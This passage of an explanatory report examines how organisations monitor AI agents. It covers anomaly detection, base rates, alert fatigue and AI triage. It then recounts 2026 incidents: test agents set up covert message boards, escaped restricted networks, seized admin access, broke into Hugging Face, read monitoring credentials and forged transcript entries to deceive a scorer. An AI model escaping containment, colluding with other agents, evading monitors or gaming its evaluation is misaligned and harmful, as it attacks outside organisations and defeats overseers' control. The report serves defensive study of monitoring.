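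Canale and Soulis's result counts against two simple rules, but a more sophisticated analysis of behaviour might do better. They acknowledge that real agents may differ from other software in their timing, for instance in how soon a command follows the end of a model's reply. They didn't test this, or any commercial endpoint detection product.

Agent Detector's perfect score should be treated with more caution. The researchers changed two of its rules after seeing errors on these same test programs, and it detected two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. The scans also took place within seconds of each agent starting. This helps because, with many providers, the tool can identify the service only while Windows still stores its address, which it does for one to five minutes. In normal use, Agent Detector scans once an hour. When the researchers scanned at 40 random moments for an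 agent that connected only occasionally, the tool found it 15 times.

Identity does seem to be the better clue, but its use is limited. Agent Detector can help a company discover an agent that nobody approved. It can't determine whether an approved agent, like the one in the purchasing example, is doing what it should.

### Learning one agent's routine

The best evidence for anomaly detection comes from agents that do the same job every time. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns an agent's normal workflow from its past tool calls and flags departures. It needs no access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. All the tool calls pass through a program called a gateway, which records each call's input, output and place in the order.

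TraceAegis uses past runs to sort an agent's tools into levels by where they usually occur, then divides each run into short units. For an agent that directs patients to the right clinic, one unit might consist of looking up the symptom, asking for a department and fetching the orthopaedics checklist. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit normally occurs, such as knee or arm pain for orthopaedics. TraceAegis first checks whether the units in a new run have occurred before and, if they have, whether their conditions hold. A run that fetches a checklist before looking up the symptom fails the first check because its steps are out of order. If a run follows the usual order but sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry, it fails the second.

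The second kind of error resembles the purchasing example, in which each step is familiar and only the meaning is wrong. TraceAegis had mixed results on these errors. The researchers built a simulated procurement agent and tested TraceAegis on 150 abnormal runs with unfamiliar sequences and 150 with familiar sequences but the wrong meaning. It caught all 150 runs with unfamiliar sequences. Of the wrong-meaning runs, it caught 130 with DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, but only 64 with the smaller Gemma-3-27B. On the clinic agent, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 caught slightly more of the wrong-meaning runs (148) than of the unfamiliar ones (141).

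The published scores imply that, with DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 21 of 300 normal procurement runs (7%) and about 10 of 300 normal clinic runs. Half the test runs were abnormal, so most alerts were right, but alerts would be much less reliable where harmful runs are rare.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that searches software for vulnerabilities. The agent works in five stages: it collects background information, prepares it, analyses the code, checks its findings by running the software, and writes a report. A team inside the company staged 140 anomalies in a sandbox, such as the agent writing its report before checking its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of them (94%).

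A fixed workflow makes that easy to spot. Five stages can occur in 120 orders, and if only one is normal, the other 119 are visibly wrong. (The company's agent had a little more freedom, since it could choose its sources and didn't always need the check.) By contrast, an office assistant that has 30 tools and takes ten steps over a task has about 590 trillion possible sequences. Many are sensible and nearly all have never been seen before, so a new sequence is weak evidence that something is wrong. TraceAegis seems to rely on the regularity of fixed workflows. When the researchers switched off the part that sorts tools into levels, its F1 score on the clinic agent (a combination of precision and detection rate, with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.97 to 0.76 with one language model and from 0.95 to 0.50 with another.

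This fits Sommer and Paxson's advice to choose a narrow target. An organisation can narrow the target by giving each agent one job, few tools and a set order of work, but this makes the agent less flexible, and flexibility is usually the reason for wanting an agent.

Liu and colleagues don't report how many false alarms TraceAegis raised in the company test, so the 94% could have come with a handful of mistaken alerts or with hundreds. The staged anomalies also broke the order of the workflow or the conditions attached to it, which are what TraceAegis checks. The test didn't include a case where an agent went through all five stages in the right order but left a serious vulnerability out of its report.

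TraceAegis also depends on clean training data. By design, new runs can add to its picture of normal behaviour but never remove anything from it. If the logs it learns from include a harmful run, the system will treat repetitions of that run as normal.

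## Why do rare harmful acts get lost among false alarms?

Half the runs in the TraceAegis tests were abnormal, but in everyday use nearly everything an agent does is harmless. When the share of harmful events (the *base rate*) is very low, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms.

### From error rates to precision

Precision, the share of alerts that are right, depends on the base rate (*π*), the detection rate (*d*) and the false-positive rate (*f*). Out of all events, a share *πd* are harmful and flagged, and a share (1 − *π*)*f* are harmless and flagged. Together these make up all the alerts, so

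precision = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Here the evidence is an alert.

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a day, ten of them harmful, and its monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On an average day, the monitor flags 9.5 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones (1% of 999,990), so fewer than one alert in a thousand points to a harmful session.

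Catching all ten harmful sessions would hardly help, because the 10,000 false alarms would remain. For half the alerts to be right, false alarms would have to fall to about 9.5 a day, which means a false-positive rate of about 9.5 in a million, roughly a thousand times lower than 1%.

The same monitor would look excellent in a test with many harmful sessions:

| Harmful sessions | Precision at 95% detection and 1% false positives |
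|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to computer break-ins. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare intrusions are. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. He doubted that any detector could reach that rate while still catching 50–70% of intrusions. A journal version, *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection*, followed in 2000.

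Axelsson guessed the number of intrusions, but the formula works for any number. It also doesn't depend on how a monitor works, so it applies to both log rules and language models. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested AlignmentCheck, a published AI monitor that asks a language model whether each of an agent's actions still serves the user's request. They calculated that if 2% of sessions were hijacked, about 10% of its alerts would be correct with an open Llama model and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also reviewed eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples.

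The 2% is an assumption, and the real rate could be far lower. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes 8%, an estimate of the share of user queries that are malicious, and acknowledges that models may misbehave at a different rate. Precision also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. At a 2% attack rate, one detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained had a precision of 11.7% when the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9% when they were hard to tell from attacks.

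### Adding a second check

The company could pass its 10,000 alerts to a second monitor with the same error rates. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the second keeps about 100 false alarms (1%) and about nine correct alerts (95%). About one in twelve of the remaining alerts is then correct, but the company misses about one harmful session a day instead of one every two days.

The gain shrinks if both monitors make mistakes on the same cases. For example, if the second monitor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 false alarms would remain.

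Before any monitor checks a session, the odds that it is harmful are about 1 to 100,000. An alert multiplies those odds by *d*/*f*, which is 95 here. A second check helps so much because a second independent alert multiplies the odds by 95 again.

Weak signals combine in the same way. Suppose some clue appears in 60% of harmful sessions and 6% of harmless ones. Alone, it multiplies the odds that a session is harmful by only ten, which is nearly useless. But five such independent clues multiply the odds by 100,000, so a session that shows all five is about as likely to be harmful as not. Only 8% of harmful sessions would show all five, though, so it usually makes more sense to add up scores than to wait for all of them.

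Security teams already do something similar under the name *risk-based alerting*. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic may each be too common to investigate, but together on one machine in one day they suggest malware. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight sets of alerts. Each alert's score combined its severity, how many other alerts surrounded it, how varied those were, how rare its type was and how irregularly it occurred. In the set where real attacks were rarest, with 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones, the combined score placed 43 of the true alerts in the top tenth. Ranking by severity alone would have placed about 29 there.

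This is a big improvement, although an analyst who read that top tenth would still find about 20 false alarms for every true one. The best version also needs data from the half hour after each alert, and its ranking was much worse without that wait. Only one of the eight datasets contained real office activity.

Roelofs and colleagues (2024) report a far better result from a company with more than 50,000 employees, where a model that combined weak signals found all 592 attacks with two false positives. This suggests very low false-alarm rates are achievable in at least some settings. Neither study was about AI agents, though. Uetz and colleagues found that the variety of alerts was the best single clue, but it may be less useful for monitoring an agent that switches between tools and tasks all day.

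### What counts as one event?

The number of false alarms produced by a 1% false-positive rate depends on whether the monitor judges whole sessions or individual actions. If each of the million sessions contains 50 actions, the company's agents perform 50 million actions a day. If each of the 10 harmful sessions contains two harmful actions, only 20 of the 50 million actions are harmful, a base rate 25 times lower than for sessions. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions would raise about 500,000 false alarms a day.

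Some monitors, such as AlignmentCheck, judge each action separately but flag the whole session if any action looks wrong. If errors were independent, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate per action would flag about 40% of harmless 50-action sessions.

Judging a whole trajectory, meaning all the agent's steps on one task, avoids this multiplication and gives the monitor more context. But in the purchasing example, the supplier already has its rivals' prices by the time the trajectory is complete. Abbasi and colleagues scored finished sessions, so their detection rates measure hijacks found afterwards, not harm prevented. Judging each session separately can also miss harmful acts that an agent spreads over several sessions.

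A monitor can also judge a group of agents that work together as a whole. Suppose the million sessions belong to 1,000 groups, and all ten harmful sessions are in the same group. The base rate is now 1 in 1,000, and a monitor with the original error rates would raise only about ten false alarms a day. However, someone would have to search 1,000 sessions after each alarm. Groups may also be harder to judge accurately than sessions, which would make the error rates worse.

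### How many alerts can people read?

Organisations rarely publish what their security teams see, but the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois gave Yang, Chen and colleagues four years of alerts from its network monitor for *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024). The monitor raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and the centre's security team has nine members. At one minute per alert, checking even 24,000 would take 50 eight-hour shifts.

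The researchers sorted 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause. Only 1,114, or about 0.01%, came from successful attacks, while at least 27% came from attacks that failed. Another 49% were *benign triggers*, in which a rule correctly matched activity that had a legitimate explanation, such as a security test the centre had ordered. The employee's Sunday-night expense claims would fall into this group.

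The 0.01% figure depends heavily on whether you count alerts or attacks, because a single attack produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. In another case, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, which produced one of that day's 24,921 alerts. The team still caught it because they had written a rule for this kind of misuse after an earlier incident. So a narrow rule can be useful even when most alerts are noise.

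This evidence comes from one centre with an unusually open network, and it leaves out alerts from sensors on individual machines. It also shows that having many alerts does not guarantee good detection, because four of the 11 successful attacks during the four years raised no relevant network alert. The team learned of those four from account owners or other sources.

When most alarms are false, analysts tend to stop taking them seriously and miss real ones. Security teams call this *alert fatigue*. Axelsson calculated that with 100 false alarms a day at his imaginary site, about 2% of alarms would be right, and he believed nobody would care about them at that point. Yang and colleagues cite the data breach at Target, an American retailer, where security tools raised alerts before the attack but the team did not act on them.

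Teams also adapt the rules to reduce false alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) found that rules that look for general signs of an attack create significantly more work than specific ones. A common remedy is an exclusion, which stops a rule from raising an alert in circumstances that have caused false alarms. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules. The collection's maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and the paper estimates that 87% of exclusions are still in force after three years. Each exclusion may have been sensible, but as they accumulate, the rules flag less and less, and some of what they no longer flag may be harmful.

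### Letting AI read the alerts

An AI system may be able to read most alerts so that people don't have to. *Triage* is the first stage of handling an alert, when somebody decides whether to close it or pass it to an analyst. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) describe building AIDA, a triage system in which one model investigates an alert, another challenges its conclusion and a third decides. AIDA's models process about 37,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per alert, so the 10,000 daily alerts in the worked example would take about 370 million tokens. That averages about 370 tokens for each of the company's million agent sessions, probably a small fraction of what the agents themselves use.

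The researchers tested AIDA on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from a staged attack. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and, judging by the published scores, wrongly passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. At the same error rates, it would cut the company's 10,000 daily alerts to about 127, nine of them correct. That is close to the result of the second check above, and few enough for a small team to read.

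Harmful actions by agents may, however, be harder to recognise than the attacks in the AIDA test. There, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server rules that none of the harmless alerts in the sample had triggered, so the two kinds of alert looked quite different. Even so, five more common ways of using a language model for triage missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports on another AI triage agent that kept 97% of true alerts but rejected only 73% of false ones, about the same share as it reports for human analysts. That agent would leave the company with about 2,700 alerts a day.

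AI triage reduces the effort needed to review each alert, but it does not change the base rate of harmful sessions. Triage also makes errors, and it helps less if it makes the same ones as the monitor. Because it reviews only alerts, it cannot catch a harmful session that the monitor never flagged.

Gaps in the logs could make triage even worse. Tsegai and colleagues found that when a model searched for activity related to an attack alert and got no results, four of the five common approaches dismissed the alert at least 88% of the time. A search for an AI agent's activity may return nothing because nobody logged what the agent did.

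## Who noticed when AI agents crossed their limits in 2026?

In the best-documented agent incident of 2026, conventional monitoring raised alerts. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff and tools had picked up signs of trouble three times before the break-in, starting in late May, but the agents carried on. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, though it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI took another week to realise the agents were its own.

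Most public information about OpenAI's side of the incident comes from OpenAI itself, which published a technical report and engaged the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate its main findings. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded earlier events in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident, so their investigation can't confirm OpenAI's account of its own alerts.

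### Three early signs at OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber work, to measure everything the models could do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents could all reach an internal store of software packages, and many used the same login for it.

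Agents had been misusing that store for weeks, in training as well as in tests. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the store asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, so the store gradually became a message board. By 26 May, agents were also using it to reach the internet. OpenAI says that around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't say what the team did about it.

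On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points to see which respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but a port sweep during the test could have looked like part of the task, because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software. A security team that often sees rules correctly flag legitimate activity may have assumed this alert was another such case. But agents had taken administrator control of the store the evening before, and responders don't seem to have discovered this until July.

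Late on 4 July (all times are UTC), the store stopped working under the volume of the agents' activity, and an alert followed on 5 July. This time the breakdown led responders to find the administrator-level compromise, and they took the store offline. They removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the weaknesses they had found and had a rebuilt store running by 01:16 on 6 July. If the agents had been less active, the store might have kept running and the compromise might have lasted longer.

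OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online. They had a new message board that afternoon.

Closing an intruder's route usually solves the immediate problem in an ordinary break-in, but after these repairs the agents still had the same reason to look for another route. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). Some of those 198 are probably impossible, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. An agent with an impossible task can only give up or cheat, and OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the activity to be highly persistent.

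Missing the early signs may also have made the later behaviour more likely. The agents that set up the July message board ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use. OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards after using improvised channels, which reinforced the habit. During one training run, a sharply rising share of agents passed each other data they shouldn't have had. If somebody had acted on the May observation, OpenAI might have changed the training as well as the store.

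### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July and were running their own commands there by late afternoon. The last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after its security team had cut off network access. The break-in therefore lasted about 58 hours.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If the week began on Monday, detection took roughly 43 to 58 hours. The company used a language model to triage its security alerts, and says linking several of them revealed the intrusion.

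A later technical timeline suggests this success was less complete. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the Italian technology company noze, several layers of Hugging Face's security, including its SIEM, produced signals during the attack. But nobody connected the signals while the attack was under way, and the system didn't raise their priority as it should have. Both accounts can be true if the alerts were eventually linked, but too late to prevent most of the damage.

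The weekend probably made the delay worse. By noze's figures, about two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions took place on Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". That wording strongly suggests the old arrangement was weaker at weekends, though Hugging Face doesn't say so.

Several tools had detected something, so Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* is only partly right to blame too little visibility into what agents do. A more specific visibility problem was that the agents had encoded much of the traffic in the logs. A plain search found only a quarter of the secrets they had taken, noze reports, and Hugging Face had to decode the traffic to find the rest.

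Failed attempts gave defenders more to sort through. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions achieved nothing, and quotes Hugging Face's warning that AI attackers increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". Thousands of failures in a weekend can alert a defender, because an employee doing normal work rarely fails that often, but they can also make the few successful actions harder to find.

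After Hugging Face learned of the intrusion, it used AI agents to reconstruct events. Its first attempts failed because commercial models refused to process the attackers' commands, apparently because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and says it finished in hours what would usually take days. It was also lucky that the agents had left logs on an outside computer. The reconstruction relied on those logs, according to the part of the timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

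### OpenAI's alert on 19 July

After Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't yet suspect its own agents.

The alert that led to the answer came at 12:03 on 19 July, when OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual requests concerning logins and permissions from accounts belonging to the package store. This was conventional anomaly detection in favourable conditions, because an account that only serves software packages should make a narrow range of requests.

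Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. They also created an administrator account, which responders deleted early the next morning. More than half of the companies surveyed by Enterprise Management Associates said that containing an out-of-scope action would take them hours, so OpenAI's response time was fairly ordinary.

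On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two during its own investigation. OpenAI learned from this that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack, according to its conference talk, which Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

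| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First note between agents to the 19 July alert | 68 days |
| First internet access through the package store to the 19 July alert | 54 days |
| Port-sweep alert to the break-in at Hugging Face | 14 days |
| Agents' return to the internet to OpenAI's next reported alert | 11½ days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's discovery of its role | 9 days |
| 19 July alert to the start of the shutdown | 5½ hours |

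### Failed detection and failed escalation

Harmful activity can continue because monitoring produces no signal, someone misjudges the signal, or the signal never reaches a person with the authority to stop the activity. Passing a signal to such a person is called *escalation*. OpenAI's account includes examples of all three failures.

Monitoring tools seem to have produced no warning between 8 and 19 July, although the agents' activity left plenty of records. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. About 1,200 agents took part, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reports no alert about any of this.

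Staff knew which test had caused the 27 June signal and that the agents were communicating, but they underestimated how serious this was.

Escalation seems to have failed after the May observation, although OpenAI's description is too brief to be sure. An internal team had seen the message board in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. Yet the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about it, or grasp its importance, when they approved repairs on 5 and 6 July. They were dealing with compromised software and didn't realise that a group of agents was cooperating.

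Each failure needs a different remedy. Better sensors might have helped after 8 July, but they would have added little on 27 June, when the sensor worked and responders found the source. On that day, staff needed a rule about which behaviour should stop a test, and someone with the authority to apply it. OpenAI has since set time limits for responding to alerts, and claims that its newer AI monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in.

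Detection rates can hide this problem. A typical evaluation would count the 27 June alert as a success because the monitor flagged a harmful event, whether or not anyone acted on it. OpenAI caught quite a lot, on several occasions, but didn't stop the agents for long. Zack Korman's remark that OpenAI had all the logs but caught nothing therefore doesn't fully fit the incident.

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI interrupted the agents on 5 July, but they were back on the internet within three days. To prevent the break-in, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the tests closed until it understood why the agents were cooperating, which might have taken weeks. The July investigation suggests that understanding them would have been difficult even with a determined effort.

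### Reading the agents' records

METR had better evidence than most investigators will get. OpenAI gave it about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. Many were several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading at an ordinary pace would need about 50 hours per transcript and roughly 30 working years to read them all.

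The investigators therefore had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

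METR thinks a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack and accounted for about 5% of the agents. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents lied, but it wasn't confident it would have noticed if they had.

The records weren't fully reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had made one command appear in place of another. The agents did this to mislead the program they believed would score their work, and METR saw no attempt to fool human investigators. All the false entries METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. But its automated search missed some, including one by the agent that founded the main message board, and a more careful forgery would be harder to find.

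Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate when each one happened. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control over the system to edit it. METR thinks the agents probably didn't edit it, but can't rule it out.

The choice of records also affected the findings. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for known steps of the intrusion. Such a search can miss activity that investigators don't already know about. After METR pointed out this gap, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, by searching for any agent that had used the main message board. METR substantially revised its report as a result.

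Investigators with different evidence reached different conclusions about the agents' motive. Hugging Face worked from a log of actions and concluded that the intruder wanted to steal the answers to the test, according to the passage in Schneier. METR could read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Many of the agents already believed that their tasks had no answer to steal. They had also found another way to produce the string of text that proves success, but expected the scoring program to reject it unless they appeared to have earned it properly. A log of files opened and commands run would look much the same under either motive.

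The agents' goal affects what a monitor should look for next. If the agents had been seeking only the answers, moving the answer files somewhere safe would have removed the incentive. Agents trying to deceive a scoring program may look anywhere that contains information about it.

### How other cases came to light

Hugging Face found the intruders in its systems within days. In several other cases, the company whose agents were responsible discovered the intrusion months later. Australia's government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had entered a Medicare statistics portal in June. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, says that in June agents also accessed a New South Wales government website and unpublished historical data on bushfires. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September, spent 48 hours reviewing it and then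 told the state government.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The Press Trust of India reports that an OpenAI agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, despite restrictions on its internet access, and that OpenAI stopped the run. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a human maintainer acted as the safeguard by refusing malicious code.

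| Act | First known sign | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face's systems, 11 July | Linked security alerts | Hugging Face | 2½ days at most |
| OpenAI agents take control of OpenAI's rebuilt package store, 13 July | Unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI | 6 days |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare statistics portal, June | OpenAI's notice to the government | OpenAI | 2 to 4 months |
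| OpenAI agents enter New South Wales website, June | OpenAI's review of its records | OpenAI | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations, from April | Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July | Anthropic | 4 months at most |
| UK AI Security Institute test produces malicious code | Maintainer's refusal | A human maintainer | Refused before acceptance |
| OpenAI agent in training reaches an outside chatbot, 20 September | OpenAI's report by 25 September | OpenAI | 5 days at most |

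Where the delay is an upper limit, the company may have noticed well before it told anyone. Anthropic's delay, for example, runs from the earliest possible date in April to the public disclosure, so it is weak evidence of how quickly Anthropic's monitoring worked.

The Australian delays are more informative. If the agents did nothing disruptive on those websites, each visit may have looked like ordinary traffic, and the websites' owners couldn't see the agents' instructions or reasoning. OpenAI could see both but didn't examine them closely enough until September. Whoever runs an agent therefore has the best chance of noticing misbehavior, even though it harms someone else.

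The maintainer didn't need to recognise an AI agent to refuse the code. Someone who checks every contribution before accepting it can reject malicious code from any source. Such checks work where a person already makes a decision, but they can't cover the thousands of actions an agent takes between those decisions.

### OpenAI's search through its records

The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to look for similar behaviour in its older records. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and could take months. OpenAI says it costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny. Three months at that rate would cost at least $45 million, which few companies could afford for a review of this kind.

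By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, including four Australian government bodies. Zahn writes in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that the agents "went too far" on these organisations' websites during training and testing, which doesn't necessarily mean that they broke in. Less than a week later, the New South Wales website became the sixth Australian government site that OpenAI had notified. The number is still rising because the review is still finding old cases, so the rise doesn't show that agents behaved worse in October than in June.

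Mills (2026) reports a far larger figure in *Scoop*, an Axios report. Unnamed sources told her that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The incidents include models getting out of test environments, setting up message boards and trying to avoid monitors.

That total includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and tests in which researchers deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents aren't known to have caused harm outside the companies. Mills's sources say that companies such as Anthropic run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour can produce a very large count.

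Mills reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to get out of its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would take about 670,000 runs. But the experiment used tasks that the model couldn't complete without getting out, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower. Nobody can calculate a rate from "tens of thousands" of incidents without knowing how many runs the companies examined and how they defined an incident.

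Even so, the figure suggests that serious incidents may be hard for monitoring to pick out. If only one in a thousand of these incidents was as serious as the Australian cases, investigators would have to find a few dozen among tens of thousands of lesser ones. An alert may be correct but not urgent. The staff who let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June had to make this kind of judgement.

### Cases missing from the record

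Many of the known cases arose under unusual conditions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without OpenAI's usual cyber filters, and most used a research model that the company never meant to release. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that models were more than a hundred times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. This is the company's own preliminary result from one test, but a large difference is plausible. Anthropic's three breaches also occurred in tests, as did cases involving Meta and Google models under evaluation by the security firm Irregular.

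These incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often an office agent with normal safeguards will misbehave. They are more useful as evidence about monitoring, because the people who missed or misjudged the signals included specialists at a leading AI company. However, those people may have paid less attention because they were watching a test, and some of their tools were less complete in the research environment than in OpenAI's products.

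The table can't include incidents that nobody has noticed, and this also distorts the delays, because a delay can be measured only once the incident is discovered. Both Australian cases in the table happened in June, but a list of known incidents made on 1 September would have included neither, and the typical delay would have looked much shorter. Any June incident that is still undiscovered already has a longer delay than those listed.

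The record is also skewed towards organisations that keep detailed logs and have the resources to search them. OpenAI could look for June's incidents in September because it still had the data. In one survey described earlier, only 49% of organisations could audit every action their agents took. If an agent at one of the others entered somebody else's website in June, that organisation may have no data left to search.

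## What changes when the system is a power grid or a water plant?

The agents in the 2026 incidents entered websites, a package store and company servers, but none is reported to have opened a valve or tripped a circuit breaker. A similar lapse in operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical processes, could cause unsafe water or a blackout. Plants have their own kinds of monitoring, which work better than office tools in some respects and worse in others.

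### How close agents are to the machinery

There seems to be no public count of AI agents connected to operational technology (OT). The most useful guide is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote with Australia's cyber agency and seven other bodies. It sorts AI uses by the Purdue model, a common way of dividing an industrial company's systems into levels, from the machinery at the bottom to the business networks at the top.

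| Level | What is there | Examples of AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Finding early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, analysis of plant data |

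CISA calls these "established and potential" uses, so the table doesn't show how common any of them is. It shows that language models typically belong at the top, where they may work on data that has left the plant's own network.

Small predictive models are the clearest case of AI already in use. Some modern controllers run them, and equipment makers increasingly build them into their devices, for example to predict how a grid's frequency will change. These models turn readings into a number or a category and don't choose which tools to call, so they aren't AI agents. It is less clear whether AI already plans maintenance or advises operators. CISA writes only that AI "may" do this work, and its one detailed example, a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, is fictional. CISA also tells operators to expect devices whose AI can modify the controls, and it gives advice for sites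 where AI updates control logic, but it names no such site.

The Australian Signals Directorate says that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure, but that infrastructure includes office systems that control no machinery. Direct control of machinery by a language model therefore looks more like a proposal than a common practice, although unpublished pilots may exist.

Even an agent that only gives advice can affect machinery. If an operator accepts its recommendation, the command comes from the operator's account, and the plant's records show a human decision.

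### Three kinds of industrial monitoring

A controller in a pumping station may receive the same request from the same computer every second for years. A *network sensor* monitors this traffic and learns which machines communicate, how often and with which commands. If a laptop that has never contacted the controller sends it a new setpoint (the value the controller is meant to maintain), the sensor raises an alert.

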